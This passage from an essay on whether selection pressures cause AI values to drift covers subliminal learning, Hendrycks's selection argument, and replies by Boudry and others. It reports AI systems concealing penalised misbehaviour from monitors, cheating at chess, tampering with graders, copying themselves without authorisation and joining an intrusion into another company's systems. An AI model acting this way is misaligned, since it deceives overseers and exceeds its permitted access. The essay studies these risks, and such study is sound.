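| Shared code and skills | An agent adopts a tool or written procedure that another agent made | Transfer between lineages, with no change to the parameters |

These practices affect variety differently. If merging two models averaged a trait, merging random pairs would halve that trait's variance each round, leaving less variation for selection to act on, though values may not average so neatly. Distillation can also make models more alike, but redesign can produce values that no earlier model had.

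### Choosing a successor's values

People are poorly equipped to make their values outlast them. Children get many of their opinions from friends, teachers and the times they live in. A founder who leaves money to a cause has to rely on a foundation staffed from the general population, and over the decades its values tend to move towards those of the people it can hire. Both kinds of successor keep only some of the original values, and the rest tend to be replaced by values that are already common.

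An agent that designs its own successor could avoid much of this. It could train the successor on its own judgements, compare their answers on difficult cases, and keep training until they agreed. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that the vast majority of future beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen. It gives the hypothetical example of Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to imitate his personality closely, then filling the Politburo, police and army with copies.

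Learning could also make a lineage better at protecting its values over time, which exact copying cannot do, provided that the experience doesn't change those values as well. For example, if an agent discovers that a certain kind of argument tends to corrupt agents like itself, it can pass that lesson on, so its descendants don't have to learn it by falling for the argument themselves.

The Forethought essay also describes how a generation that designs the next to share its views could shut off a source of moral progress. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them, and moral progress may work the same way.

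Accurate inheritance has the same drawback as exact copying, because a value that helps its holders grow can spread further when their successors reliably keep it.

### How fast inherited learning changes a population

In 1994, the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman reported that simulated populations improved much faster when individuals passed on what they had learned than when they passed on only the genes they had started with.

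The same year, Darrell Whitley, Scott Gordon and Keith Mathias found a drawback to Lamarckian inheritance. Their programs searched for the best value of a mathematical function, improving each candidate solution through small changes before it reproduced. In the Lamarckian version, descendants inherited the improved solution. In the other version, the improvement raised a candidate's chance of reproducing, but its descendants inherited the original solution. On some functions, the Lamarckian search got stuck on a solution that small changes couldn't improve, while the other version found the best one.

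Hodgson and Knudsen expect the same trouble in nature, where a species that passed on every adjustment genetically could adapt too quickly to present conditions and lose the adaptations its ancestors had accumulated under different conditions. Takahiro Sasaki and Mario Tokoro found something similar in simulations later in the 1990s, in which Lamarckian populations did better in a stable environment but worse in a changing one.

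These experiments used tiny programs and measured performance rather than values. But the speed advantage has also appeared in more elaborate simulations. *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023) compares two populations of simulated robots whose bodies and controllers both evolved. The robots learned in both populations but passed on their learning in only one. That population found better bodies sooner, and its new robots performed relatively well before they had learned anything themselves.

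Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a mathematical model to quantify the difference. In each generation, every individual chooses between two actions, only one of which will let it reproduce. A lineage that always chose the same action would eventually die out, so a lineage grows fastest in the long run by splitting its members between the two in proportion to how often each succeeds. The environment then changes so that the ideal share choosing the first action rises from 40% to 60%, but only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. Lo and Zhao calculated how long the population would take to reduce the loss of growth caused by outdated behaviour by 99%.

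With Darwinian inheritance, cutting the lost growth to a hundredth of its original level takes about 145 generations, because the rare lineage has to outgrow all the others. With Lamarckian inheritance, the outdated lineage also closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passes on the improvement. The lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so the gap has to shrink to a tenth of its original size, which takes 22 generations (0.9²² ≈ 0.1). If agents also try one deliberate improvement of random size per generation, the average falls to 6.2 generations.

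The target that agents learn toward may be wrong. Suppose the evaluator rewards a share of 55% when the ideal is 60%. Lo and Zhao prove that the agents approach the wrong target as fast as they would the right one, and that trying more variants gets them there sooner. Selection eventually corrects the population, because the rare lineage that behaves correctly still grows faster. But with these numbers its advantage is only about 0.5% per generation, so it would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population.

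This correction gives little reason to worry less about value drift, because the model defines the right behaviour as whatever makes a lineage grow fastest. If developers had aimed for values that slow growth a little, selection would act against those values as it does against mistakes.

### Mistakes that descendants inherit

Lamarck's theory doesn't easily explain why animals would inherit only improvements. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that a giraffe that passed on its stretched neck should also pass on its rheumatism and failing eyesight. They argue that only natural selection could have produced a mechanism that kept the improvements and discarded the injuries. So even if Lamarckian inheritance exists somewhere, it doesn't replace Darwinian selection. Their *Why we need a generalized Darwinism* (2006) also defends this conclusion.

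In AI development, tests do this sorting, and they let through any change in values that they don't measure.

OpenAI describes a harmless case in *Where the goblins came from*. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. A feedback loop in training spread the habit to ChatGPT's other modes. A single goblin in an answer looked charming, and OpenAI looked for the cause only after the habit became hard to miss across several generations of models. It then withdrew the personality and removed the reward.

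A developer can easily search for the word "goblin", but a slightly weaker commitment to honesty would be much harder to find, and every later copy of the agent would inherit it.

### Subliminal learning

Developers cannot always stop a trait from spreading by inspecting the data that passes between models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but properly formatted numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but never saw the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, it chose owls over 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Control students trained on an ordinary model's numbers showed no such jump. The team also found the effect when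 they used computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour rather than a favourite animal.

Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the base model's. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. A student that starts from the base model and takes a small step to reduce the squared error between its outputs and the teacher's moves its parameters in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The part of this step that points towards the teacher is proportional to |*J*Δ|², which cannot be negative.

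So the student moves closer to the teacher or sideways, but never away, whatever the training data are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. Their proof doesn't show how much of any particular trait the student will pick up, and it assumes both models started from the same parameters. In their experiments, the owl preference did not pass between models built on different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

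Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the main finding but got uneven results. A control version of Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, compared with about 78% for a student whose teacher favoured Trump. However, some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and the model Ministral showed almost no effect. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish numbers generated by a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones, so filtering the data more carefully might not have helped.

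Students can also pick up traits more consequential than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) got a teacher to cheat at chess by tampering with the game, then trained students on number sequences it had generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names, although its training data contained neither names nor French. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may also acquire traits related to its teacher's, so the inherited value need not be an exact copy.

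It is no longer so clear whether the models need a common base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the starting parameters, training data, size and design of small models and found some transfer in every condition. But a common base made it much stronger. When teacher and student were built on the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and were trained on their data in different orders, 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models.

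Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a training method that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters. The effect vanished in their experiments when they trained all the parameters instead. Tang and colleagues did find it with full training, though in a much smaller model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

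Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appeared only when the test used the same system prompt as the training. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the original prompt but in only 12.9% without it, not far above the 8.9% for an untrained model. Because the trait depends on the prompt, this kind of inheritance is an unreliable way to spread values. A developer who tests a model under only one prompt may also miss the trait.

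On this evidence, subliminal learning is a greater risk within a family of models than between rival families. This still affects much of AI development, because developers often train a model on the outputs of a closely related one. The mathematics applies equally to good values, so a trustworthy teacher model might pass on some of its trustworthiness in the same way.

### Which term of the Price equation changes

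When a parent succeeds in giving its successor the same values, Δ*z* is close to zero and so is the transmission term. Deliberate redesign and inherited mistakes both make the term larger in magnitude, and can do so suddenly. If copying errors remove a value from 0.1% of descendants in each generation, the term is tiny, but if a training mistake removes the value from a model that accounts for half the population, the term is −0.5 in a single generation.

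Passing on skills can reduce the selection term. In the earlier example, agents with a certain value had a relative fitness of 1.1, compared with 0.9 for the rest. Suppose their whole advantage came from a better way of writing software. Once the other agents copy the method, every agent has a fitness of 1, the covariance is zero, and the value stops spreading. This is the best case for the idea that learning weakens premise 3, but it requires agents to copy the method without also picking up the value. The chess and owl experiments suggest that this isn't guaranteed when the models are closely related.

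Transfer between lineages can appear in either the selection term or the transmission term, depending on who counts as a student's parent. Suppose 10 out of 100 agents hold a value, every agent makes one copy of itself, and each of the 10 then teaches the value to a different copy that lacked it. The share holding the value rises from 10% of the original agents to 20% of the copies. If the students count as descendants of the agents they were copied from, all agents have the same fitness, and the whole change is in the transmission term. If they count as descendants of their teachers, each teacher has two descendants and 10 other agents have none, so the whole change is in the selection term.

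If teacher models count as parents, a model's fitness includes how many other models train on its outputs, which a comparison of profits or customers would miss. A value could therefore spread widely without helping the models that hold it do their work any better, as long as developers keep using those models' outputs as training data.

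## Who does the selecting

People still make most of the choices that determine which AI systems spread. Developers choose which models to release and which to train further, and customers choose which ones to pay for. Huxley's gardener made similar choices, and his roses survived the gorse for as long as he kept making those choices. Since 2023, researchers have disputed whether people can protect values in AI systems in the same way. Some think human choice changes the outcome, while others think competition leaves people so little choice that AI systems will evolve much as if nobody were choosing.

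### Hendrycks's argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI development meets all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. They inherit traits because developers copy and modify earlier systems, and usually reuse designs and data that worked before even when training a model from scratch. They differ in fitness because people adopt some systems much more widely than others.

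He expects competition between firms and between armies to create the selection pressure. In one of his scenarios, a company's AI spends a year writing advertisements from detailed human instructions. The company then finds it more efficient just to ask for a new campaign, and later gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that withhold this kind of control lose ground to competitors that grant it.

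Agents with weaker scruples then have an advantage because they have more options. An agent told never to break the law and one told not to get caught will behave alike most of the time, but only the second will commit a crime when it could gain from one undetected. Hendrycks also expects selection to favour systems that seem more useful than they are, and systems that are hard to switch off. If a company can easily deactivate one AI but has built another into its daily operations, it will probably keep the second.

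He calls such traits selfish, but he uses the word broadly. A system is selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to, so even an AI that puts somebody out of work can count as selfish. An agent could be selfish in this sense and still have exactly the values its owner wanted.

His historical evidence is more about control than selfishness. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and language models picked up abilities that their developers had not planned. At each step, developers accepted less understanding in return for better performance. This supports his claim that competition can override a preference for safety, but it doesn't show that the systems' values got worse.

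In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that he doesn't separate artificial selection from natural selection because he thinks the people nominally in control have little freedom. A developer that selects against selfish traits may produce a less competitive agent, and somebody else can still build the more competitive one. Once people depend on an agent, it may be too late to select against it, just as it is too late to shut down the internet and design a more secure one. He argues that because developers mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He grants that artificial selection could be powerful if there were only one agent, free from competitive pressure and not yet part of people's lives.

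### Darwinian spaces and domesticated dogs

The fullest reply is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. They use a scale from a 2009 book by Peter Godfrey-Smith, who placed evolving populations in what he called a Darwinian space. In a clear case of natural selection, there is plenty of variation, copying is accurate but imperfect, and small changes in design usually have small effects on fitness. Other populations are marginal cases. An empire can outgrow its rivals without reproducing in any clear sense, and most computer viruses reproduce without varying.

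Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is a long way from the clear cases:

| | Clear cases of natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often large changes that engineers design |
| Lines of descent | A branching tree | A tangle, because developers borrow from rivals |
| Selection | Blind | Guided by people who can partly foresee the results |

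They consider the last row the most important. Even if new variants arose at random, a selector with foresight could favour traits that would lose in the wild.

Dogs are their main example. In domestication, an outside agent decides which individuals reproduce, and breeders have used this form of evolution to make many dogs meek and obedient. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or prevent them from breeding. This process meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as evolution in the wild does, yet it produces the opposite of selfishness. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then predicts the results as if selection were blind.

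They add that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. In both cases, the result depends on what the breeder wants.

The comparison with dogs may also give breeders too much credit. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that domestic species are simply those under human control, because such species emerged from a wider variety of interactions. If they are right, some of the tameness of domestic animals may have arisen without breeders.

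Boudry and Friederich are right that the selector matters for predicting which traits will evolve. But this doesn't answer the main point of Hendrycks's appendix, which is about how freely the selector can choose. A breeder who would lose his farm unless he bred fierce dogs would probably breed them, however much foresight he had.

### Markets whose outcome nobody intends

Boudry and Friederich respond with two examples of risky technologies that became safer in competitive industries. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights, so they investigate accidents and advertise their safety records. When a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the attack exposed serious lapses in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although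 some critics had expected competition to produce cheap and dangerous reactors.

However, neither industry competed freely, because governments regulated both. Boudry and Friederich's conclusion depends on strict regulation, liability laws and customers who want safety. They even cite analysts who think nuclear safety rules have become excessive and have held the industry back. An industry left to itself would hardly have chosen such rules. The nuclear case therefore shows that an authority outside the competition can protect something the competitors might have sacrificed, which is a way of denying premise 4.

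A plane crash is also easy to notice, and it kills the airline's customers. An AI agent that becomes less honest may harm people other than its buyer, or may even please the buyer. If an agent helps a company mislead its suppliers, the company has little reason to complain.

Boudry and Friederich recognise two other differences. The first is that AI has many more uses than a reactor, so regulators may not foresee every way it can fail. They reply that more uses bring more testing, by more people with different requirements. The second is that AI systems are opaque, but they point out that plants and animals were opaque too, to breeders who knew nothing about DNA. Their example is less reassuring than they suggest, because those breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. A poisonous potato is discovered soon after people eat it, but an agent with a bad value may work well for years before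 anyone notices the problem.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists developers, consumers and regulators among those whose choices determine which models people use, copy or ban. Their aims can conflict, and their choices together may produce a result that none of them wanted. Suppose ten firms would each prefer a scrupulous agent, but an unscrupulous one would raise profits enough for any firm that used it to drive the others out of business. Each firm might switch for fear that the others will, even though all ten foresee the consequences and regret them.

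Two recent studies examine this kind of pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Participants who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, though unsafe choices became less common when the private risk was highest. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between users and developers, in which building a safe system costs the developer more. Strong punishment for unsafe systems makes safe development more attractive, while weak enforcement lets unsafe strategies persist or even dominate. Both studies are highly simplified and neither measures AI systems' values, but they support Hendrycks's doubts about how freely selectors choose.

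Boudry and Friederich admit that markets can have results nobody intended. They claim only that such markets aren't blind and needn't produce agents that seek dominance. They may be right, but values can drift without blind selection or dominance-seeking agents. If foresighted firms reluctantly adopted agents that cared a little less about honesty each year, that would be value drift even if no agent ever sought power.

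### Agents that deceive their selectors

An AI system that understands how people are selecting it might hide the traits they want to remove. Boudry and Friederich raise this objection but reply that it threatens to become circular, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They also say that in a truly Darwinian process, deception would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

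The charge of circularity holds against a system that plans its deception, but selection can also favour misleading behaviour that nobody plans. A moth whose wings resemble a predator's eyes does not know it is deceiving anything. Likewise, harmful beliefs spread in Eicher's simulation just because they looked good to evaluators.

Harris (2026) proves a general result of this kind in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In his model, each AI designs possible successors, and people decide how much computing power to give them. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree because a lineage that keeps redesigning itself almost never returns to an earlier program.

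Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because an AI could design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one still, and so on. A lineage's long-run success depends on how fit its members are now and how good they are at designing successful descendants. But Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Under these conditions, the population concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach.

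If an AI's fitness is its real usefulness plus whatever it gains by deceiving evaluators, selection favours both usefulness and deception. An AI that is as useful as its rivals but better at deceiving people gets more computing power.

Harris suggests judging AIs by their performance on well-defined computational tasks, so that there is no human evaluator to deceive. But agents may find ways to cheat on these tasks too. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 test at OpenAI with about 1,200 agents. Much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

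Boudry and Friederich's demand for evidence of gradual build-up is more reasonable. None of this evidence shows deception increasing over many generations of released models. Developers do retrain models that they catch misbehaving, but this selects only against the misbehaviour they detect. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. In Lo and Zhao's own model, penalties produce real compliance only within a certain range. Weaker penalties leave misbehaviour advantageous, and stronger ones make evading the evaluators the better strategy.

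Boudry and Friederich set aside deception that doesn't build up over generations, since it wouldn't be Darwinian. That is fair in a paper about natural selection, though they acknowledge that the distinction would be little comfort after a catastrophe.

### The dispute in 2026

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS, warning that AI may soon become capable of Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, as posted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

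In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes his critics' main objections to his comparison with dogs and answers each. He notes that they largely accept the distinction between domestication and blind selection. The clearest example of an ecosystem in their paper is Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone designing them.

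They also think some current research is moving closer to an ecosystem, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive and has a language model write a new version. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests that decide which agents produce descendants, so this is still breeding.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeders selected animals for traits such as fur or milk, which didn't make them harder to control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which closes the gap in intelligence that lets people stay in charge. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents with wider abilities. In an earlier paper, he and Friederich said that a chess program has a narrow goal and no conception of what it is. They also expected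 developers to have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation.

Another objection is that nobody controls how AI models are bred. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, so hobbyists, customers and rival firms all affect which versions spread. Boudry compares them to the thousands of farmers who developed medieval crops, and argues that selectors with different tastes are less likely to produce one dangerous type. That is a good reply if their tastes differ, but if nearly all of them want profit or attention, they will select for similar traits.

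Later selectors can also undo the work of earlier ones. A developer might select for docility, and then a social media platform might favour the versions that keep users online longest. Boudry says this is still breeding by people for human purposes, and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. But his comparison also shows that human selection doesn't guarantee a result users want, since many smokers wish the companies hadn't succeeded.

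In July, PNAS published a short version of Boudry's case as *Domesticated, not feral*. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) had made a similar case in May. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can fail even under human control, because people can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action when the possible damage is irreversible.

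Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution can itself do harm, and blames it for blocking nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. He also denies that language models really deceive anyone. How many copies of a gene survive can depend on whether a deception succeeds, but he thinks a deployed model's future doesn't depend on deception in this way. *Instrumental succession* attributes apparent self-preservation in AI systems to imitation of the human behaviour in their training data. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, adds that organisms have to keep themselves alive, whereas language models produce things for others and take their goals from users' prompts.

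These arguments make it less likely that today's language models have the drives of evolved animals, but they don't rule out drift through selection. If a model attracts more users by misleading them, and its developer builds the next model from it, then its parameters do spread because of the deception, even if the model has no desires.

Boudry nonetheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. He and Friederich had already conceded that AIs that reproduced without supervision and competed for resources could gravely endanger human societies. He also accepts his opponents' warning that imperfect efforts to eliminate such agents would select for those best at evading elimination, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. But he expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, with tame AI systems used against feral ones. The biologists want to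 prevent that arms race from starting. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's report on their paper, they recommend absolute, centralised human control over AI reproduction.

### How far AI systems control their own copying

Another part of the rejoinder is that AI systems can already copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which systems did so without explicit prompting, and a 2026 study in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. In the OpenAI test that Lo and Zhao describe, about 700 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

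To reproduce independently, a feral population would have to copy itself, obtain computing power for generation after generation, pass on variations, and survive attempts to delete it. None of these cases shows all of this, and Müller and colleagues say that the copying they describe is not yet a result of evolution. People still decide which systems run on a large scale, but their control now depends less on AI systems being unable to copy themselves and more on people owning the computers and being able to remove unwanted copies.

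Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to measure how close a system is to evolving. They would check five properties:

- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist
- whether it can modify them
- whether rewards, popularity or survival favour some versions over others
- what access it has to outside resources, such as cloud computers

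Some systems already have several of these properties. Rana and Singh describe an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. They would require developers to keep records of each agent's ancestry and to prevent agents from acquiring cloud computing by themselves. Checking for each property separately seems more useful than asking whether AI is domesticated or feral, because one system may have four of the properties and another only one.

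If some agents escaped human control, they would start with whatever traits people had given them. A commenter on Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred. AI agents could stay docile even longer if they copied themselves exactly and all started out equally docile.

### Cowen's demand for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had drawn such extreme conclusions without a formal model. He wrote that a model should include two factors. One is that people will spread the AIs that please them, at least at first, and few people want a ruthless assistant. The other is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which reward an agent for serving someone whose interests differ from its own. People might stop investing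 in AIs that did no useful work under such contracts.

Models now cover the first of these. In Harris's model, people control the resources that each AI receives. Lo and Zhao's model also lets human responses and AI behaviour evolve together. In it, an aligned AI instance uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed one uses everything to copy itself. If the help benefits all AI lineages equally, the helpers lose, because they give up resources that their rivals put into copying.

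Alignment can still spread because it acts as insurance. Instances of the same lineage share parameters and infrastructure, so one failure can stop them all. If people prefer to restore the instances that have helped them, a lineage with some aligned instances can recover.

As an invented example, suppose a self-directed instance leaves two copies in a normal generation and an aligned one leaves 1.5. In one generation out of ten, a failure stops the whole lineage, and people restore every aligned instance and no others. A completely self-directed lineage disappears at its first failure, while a completely aligned one grows by about 44% per generation in the long run. The fastest-growing mixture has 40% aligned instances and grows by about 55%.

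The advantage depends on people knowing which instances to restore. In this example, if they mistakenly restore more than about 31% of the self-directed instances, the fastest-growing lineage has no aligned instances. The same happens if more than 31% of its instances can recover without human help, even if people make no mistakes. Lo and Zhao derive both kinds of limit in general form and also find that a growing AI population can remove the incentive by spreading limited human help too thinly.

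Selection may favour some alignment, but too little for people to survive. An AI population that can grow without people could keep doing some useful work for them while its other activities reduce the human population. If AIs cannot restore themselves, however, a decline in the human population also weakens the AIs. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, this prevents the AIs from eliminating people.

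Cowen now has the kind of model he asked for, but it doesn't include contracts. Lo and Zhao don't assume that AIs deliberately choose to cooperate, and Harris's AIs don't adjust their designs to how people behave, but an agent would have to do something like this to respond to a contract. The models also don't establish a probability of catastrophe. They show which quantities would have to be measured, such as how accurately people reward good behaviour and how well AIs recover without people, and nobody has good estimates of either.

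### When a selector protects values

A selector with foresight can favour traits that would otherwise die out, so Hendrycks is wrong to treat the distinction between artificial and natural selection as unproductive. But foresight protects values only if the selector's own values are stable and it is free to act on them. A firm in close competition may have stable values and still adopt an agent it dislikes. A monopolist could be choosy, but its managers in fifty years may want something different from what its founders wanted.

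What people select can also change what they want, even while they remain in control of the selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a higher content of THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry finds such talk misleading because plants have no plans, but plants don't need plans to change what breeders want. People who come to depend on a drug may choose stronger varieties than they would have wanted at the start. Hendrycks expects people to grow attached to AIs that are charming or that imitate dead relatives, and to be outraged at suggestions to destroy them.

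Lo and Zhao find that selection can also act on the people who select AIs. Checking which AIs behave well takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits of better AI behaviour, so people who don't check can do better than those who do. Even if checking brings the checkers some extra benefit, it lasts only if enough people already do it. When fewer people check, AIs become less aligned, and the remaining checkers have less reason to continue. Lo and Zhao also find that alignment established by restricting deployment gradually erodes once the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it.

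AI agents might eventually make better selectors than people. Boudry and Friederich doubt that superintelligent AIs would submit to blind evolution when they could plan their own evolution. An agent that checked its successors against a stored original, as the Forethought report proposes, would select by standards that hardly changed. But it would protect its own values, whether or not people shared them. It would also need enough freedom from competition to reject a more capable successor that didn't share those values.

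## Whether selection favours some values when every agent plans ahead

Premise 3 of the argument for value drift is that values affect fitness. Among animals they clearly do, since an animal that wants neither food nor offspring leaves no descendants. But in 2013, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this link exists mainly because animals plan badly. If he is right, AI agents that plan well could compete for a very long time without selection favouring one agent's values over another's.

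### Why good planners behave alike

Christiano's argument has four steps:

1. Almost anything an agent might want from the distant future takes resources. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people needs matter and energy, and so does one that wants to fill it with copies of itself.
2. An agent that works backwards from its goal will notice this. It will survive, gather resources and defend them first, and spend them on its goal later.
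3. Selection acts on what agents do. If agents with different goals do the same things while they compete, selection cannot tell their goals apart.
4. The exception is patience. Agents that care more about the distant future save more, so they grow faster.

Animals rarely plan more than a short way ahead, so they had to evolve direct desires for food, sex and status. Christiano saw a similar pattern in human organisations, where those that value expansion for its own sake expand easily, while others struggle to expand without compromising their values. He hoped that better planners would not have this difficulty.

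A patient agent can outgrow one that spends early. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and earn 5% a period on what they own. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a fifth of its earnings each period and so grows at 4%. After 100 periods the spender holds about 28% of the total, and after 460 it holds just over 1%. These shares are the same whether it spends the money on parties or hospitals. If the spender had waited, it would still own half of the total and could build far more hospitals.

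Christiano drew an optimistic conclusion from this. Selfish desires are mostly about what happens to a person fairly soon, so they should lose influence to desires about what society will be like in the long run. He thought people's long-run desires were close to their stated moral views. He guessed that, by his own values, a world that followed a mixture of these desires might be worse than his ideal by a factor of ten, but probably not by a factor of a thousand.

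That guess is about what people happen to want. The argument about selection doesn't support it, because a patient tyrant saves as diligently as a patient philanthropist.

### How far selection favours patience

Evolution has not made people very patient. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, the anthropologist Alan Rogers calculated how much people would discount the future if natural selection had shaped their preferences. His result implies a long-term interest rate of ln 2 per generation, or about 2% a year. At that rate, a benefit has to double to be worth waiting a generation for. The factor is two because a child carries only half of each parent's genes.

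An exact copy carries everything the original did, so this reason for impatience disappears. In an online discussion in April 1997, Robin Hanson predicted that the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction would win out, suggesting a future of "very patient" descendants. When a participant called The Low Golden Willow asked whether he meant cloning oneself or designing one's offspring, Hanson replied that he thought the analysis was the same either way.

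In a later essay, *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson explains why patience isn't already dominant. Long-term planning is difficult, and the people who do it have poor incentives to get it right. Someone can live comfortably off a fifty-year plan that fails after they retire, whereas a failed five-year plan can wreck a career. It took a lot of cultural selection just to get farmers to save grain for the winter. Hanson still expects competition to produce organisations that care about the distant future and can plan for it. He welcomes this because they would not neglect risks such as extinction, though he is somewhat uneasy that their preferences might differ from those of the people alive at the time.

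Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, doubts that caring about the future always brings influence over it. People who care about the distant future have more reason to fear irreversible mistakes and are more aware that they might reject their present values after further thought. They may therefore hesitate to act drastically, while someone with short-term aims reshapes an institution for personal advantage and accidentally changes the next century. The objection is weak when influence comes from steady saving, because patience then earns a predictable return. It is stronger if influence depends on a few risky opportunities to seize power, because cautious people then leave those opportunities to others who care less about the future.

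Crawford also disputes Christiano's optimism about which patient agents will win. In his model, patient altruists who start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, compared with 1 for everyone else, make up 60% after ten periods. Crawford then adds patient fanatics, such as political or religious extremists, who start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share now peaks at just over 20% and then declines, while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

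Crawford accepts that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 while the other nine spread at 0.8. Some fanatical group is always outgrowing the altruists, but the altruists can come to outnumber all of them because each fanatical group's rate averages only 0.92 over a full cycle.

Since Crawford chose these rates himself, the model cannot show who would win, and he concludes only that nobody should be confident either way. His fanatics also spread mostly by winning converts in times of fear, whereas planning agents spread by copying themselves. But he is right that selection for patience doesn't select for kindness. He also suggests that fanatics may gain power because they are readier to use force and ignore moral limits. If so, step 3 fails, because agents with different values no longer act the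 same way.

### Stealing a rival's strategy

Christiano later named step 3 and looked for exceptions to it in his essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The essay considers a world that people share with unaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals conflict with what people want. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that wins them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use.

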